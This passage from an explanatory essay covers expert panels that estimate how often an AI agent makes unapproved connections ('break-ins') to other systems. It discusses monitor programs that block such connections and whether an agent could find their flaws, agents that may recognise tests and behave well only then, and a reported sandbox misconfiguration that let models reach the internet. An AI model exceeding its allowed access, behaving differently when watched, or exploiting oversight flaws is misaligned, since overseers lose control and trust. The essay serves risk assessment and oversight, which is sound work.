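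The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is also voluntary, comes closer to structured elicitation. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers of the most advanced models estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk their existing models have reached. They may give these estimates as probability distributions and base them on combined forecasts and surveys, but must justify them and state their assumptions and uncertainties. Estimating this timing is still different from estimating what a model will do.

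*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, says that developers analyse risks by drawing on "expert consultation" and sources such as scientific literature and incident databases, and by estimating the likelihood and severity of each risk. A structured panel would count as expert consultation, but so would a few phone calls to experts. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce of signatories has discussed combining different companies' forecasts into an industry view. A combined forecast would be useful, but the companies have similar commercial interests, so their agreement would not be independent confirmation.

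### Nothing like the strength of rock

At Yucca Mountain, the strength of the rock eventually showed that the most extreme estimates of shaking were impossible. No tested theory of AI training limits how often a system can misbehave in this way, so an evaluator could answer 1 in 10 or 1 in a billion without contradicting any known law. This is the most serious objection to the panel, and its members cannot answer it by discussing the evidence more carefully.

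Engineers can partly make up for the lack of tests by limiting what the agent can do. Suppose a separate program blocks the agent's connections to systems that the user has not approved, but mistakenly allows 1 in 1,000. Even an agent that attempted one break-in on every task would then succeed in only about 1 in 1,000 tasks. This limits the harm whatever the agent is disposed to do. It fails if the mistakes come from a single flaw that the agent can find and use every time, so testers would have to instruct the agent to look for one. They can run that test whether or not the agent would ever look for a flaw on its own.

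Records of real use can help check very low estimates. If auditors have checked 2 million comparable tasks by an earlier version and found no break-in, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.5 per million for that version. An evaluator who is 95 per cent sure that the new agent's rate is below 1 in a billion should have to give other evidence for a figure 1,500 times lower, and a general claim that the training was good would not be enough.

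### Nine experts who read the same papers

People who understand frontier AI systems have often read the same papers and worked at the same few institutions, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Treating their opinions as independent can make the combined estimate far too confident. Suppose all nine evaluators think there is a 20 per cent chance that the agent has a dangerous fault, which is odds of 1 to 4. If each opinion rested on separate evidence, an analyst starting from even odds would multiply them to get 1 to 4⁹, or about one chance in 262,000. But if all nine took their 20 per cent from the same paper, the answer should still be 20 per cent.

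Averaging avoids this error but can still make the result look more reliable than it is. By the formula used earlier for artificial panels, nine experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide only as much information as 1.8 independent experts. Adding another nine would raise that only to 1.9.

The organisers can estimate the correlation from the seed questions by checking whether the evaluators tend to err in the same direction. They can also ask each evaluator which evidence most influenced their answer, and publish how often each item is named. If seven of the nine name one experiment, readers will know that the result depends on that experiment.

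It would be better still to give the evaluators different evidence at first. One group could see only the agent's behaviour in tests, and another only its training history and the results of interpretability tools. Each group would answer, then see the other's evidence and answer again. Agreement at the first stage would mean more than agreement among nine people who had read the same file. If the groups disagreed, the organisers would know which kind of evidence had led to which answer. The drawback is that everyone's first answers would rest on half the evidence.

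### Experts with something to gain

A panellist who works for the developer may gain from a release, and a campaigner may want an alarming number. As at Livermore, one very high answer can dominate the panel's average, but a very low one barely moves it. If eight evaluators put the mean rate at 10 break-ins per million tasks, a ninth who says 1,000 raises the average to 120, while a ninth who says zero lowers it only to 8.9.

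So a single evaluator who wants a reassuring result can do little by giving a low number. Influencing which experts the organisers invite, which branches they discuss and what evidence they see would have more effect. The developer has the most control over all three, so the rules on random transcripts, outside members and reviewers protect the panel more than a search for biased answers does.

To guard against an inflated number, the organisers can publish the result with and without each evaluator, and the reviewers can examine the reasons of anyone who changes it greatly. They should not drop an answer merely because it is an outlier, as the DOE's treatment of Livermore's Expert 5 showed. Evaluators also have some reason to be honest if they know that others will compare their answers with the count after 90 days. This comparison works better for the milder act than for break-ins, and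 it comes too late for the release in question.

### Separating doubt from probability

Critics of a panel may say that "53 break-ins per million tasks" sounds like a measurement but is a guess. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests ways to state uncertainty without reducing it to one probability.

Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. If the unseen sides are like the seen ones, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But you have seen only one star, so the strength of the evidence for rolling a star, which Lohn calls Belief, is 1/6. You have seen only two blank sides, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility is the share of the die you haven't seen.

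Experts can answer in the same way by dividing their confidence among "it will happen", "it will not happen" and "I don't know". Belief is the first share, and Plausibility is the first and third shares added together. Suppose two of the panel's evaluators consider whether the agent will exceed the board's limit. Evaluator A is impressed by the agent's clean test results, while Evaluator B suspects that the agent recognised the tests.

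| | Will exceed the limit (Belief) | Will not | Don't know | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | 5% | 60% | 35% | 40% |
| Evaluator B | 10% | 10% | 80% | 90% |
| Combined, Dempster's rule | 8.6% | 61.5% | 29.9% | 38.5% |
| Combined, Yager's rule | 8.0% | 57.5% | 34.5% | 42.5% |
| Combined, logarithmic pooling | 8.4% | 29.0% | 62.6% | 71.0% |

Dempster's and Yager's rules both multiply the evaluators' shares. The combined share for exceeding the limit comes from cases where both evaluators say it will happen, or one says so and the other doesn't know:

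0.05 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.10 = 0.08

The share on which they contradict each other is 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.065. Yager's rule adds this share to "don't know". Dempster's rule discards it and divides everything else by 1 − 0.065, which turns 0.08 into 0.086.

Both rules assume that the experts bring independent evidence. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling for experts who interpret the same evidence differently, as these two do. It takes the square root of the product of the two shares in each column, then scales the results to add up to 1. The Plausibility of exceeding the limit is then 71 per cent, nearly twice as high as under Dempster's rule, because logarithmic pooling does not count the same reassuring test results twice.

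The three-way answers also show that the evaluators disagree mainly about whether the clean tests count as evidence of good behaviour, since their Beliefs are only five points apart. Lohn converts the answers into a probability by dividing the first share by the sum of the first two. This gives 8 per cent for Evaluator A and 50 per cent for Evaluator B, which makes them seem to disagree about how dangerous the agent is. Lohn shows that two groups of forecasters whose probabilities of extinction from AI differed by a factor of 250 could, in principle, have had the same Belief.

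Evaluator B's 50 per cent also shows a weakness of the conversion. The figure rests on only a fifth of that evaluator's confidence, so it would be a poor basis for a decision. Lohn acknowledges that the various rules can give different and sometimes paradoxical results. Suppose one expert is 99 per cent sure that an agent's fault is trivial and 1 per cent that it is moderate, and another is 99 per cent sure that it is severe and 1 per cent that it is moderate. Combining their views with Dempster's rule gives certainty that the fault is moderate, which both experts thought very unlikely.

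A board also cannot compare a Plausibility of 71 per cent with a limit of 10 break-ins. It needs a rate, and a distribution over possible rates already separates chance from doubt better than a single probability does. Lohn does not suggest abandoning probability, but recommends that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is for an event and how strong it is against. The panel could put those two questions to each evaluator in a few minutes and publish the answers beside the distribution.

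### If nobody trusts the number

A board might reject the estimate of 106 break-ins and still find the study worth its cost. Murray and colleagues argue that building a risk model is useful even before anyone puts numbers on it, because it reveals the largest uncertainties and shows where more tests would help most. In the invented study, the 5 per cent chance of a rate of 1 in 1,000 accounts for 94 per cent of the mean, so the panel can rank possible experiments by how much they would tell the company about that chance:

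| Disagreement | Experiment | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Do clean tests mean anything if the agent recognises tests? | 5,000 tests disguised as customers' work | If all are clean, expected break-ins fall from 106 to 7, within the board's limit |
| Would people catch improper connections? | Instruct the agent to get improper requests approved | Approval keeps break-ins within the limit only if people catch at least 91 per cent |
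| Is the ordinary rate 1 in a million or 1 in 100,000? | Hundreds of thousands of further tests | Halving the weight on 1 in 100,000 lowers the mean by only 2 per cent |

The first experiment deserves the most effort because it could allow the company to release the agent without the approval step. Its value depends on how well the tests are disguised. If the agent recognised nine out of ten tests as tests and behaved well in those, 5,000 clean results would lower the expected number only to about 68. The third experiment is the easiest to automate and the least useful.

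These rankings depend on the panel's weights, but they are less sensitive to them than the estimate is. If the evaluators had given the 1 in 1,000 rate a weight of 2 per cent instead of 5, the expected number of break-ins would have fallen by more than half, but the disguised tests would still have come first.

The written reasons would also let people check assumptions that no one had thought to question. A panel estimating how Anthropic's models would behave in security exercises would probably have listed the assumption that the test environment was sealed. A reviewer could then have asked for a check, which might have revealed the configuration mistake before any model reached the internet.
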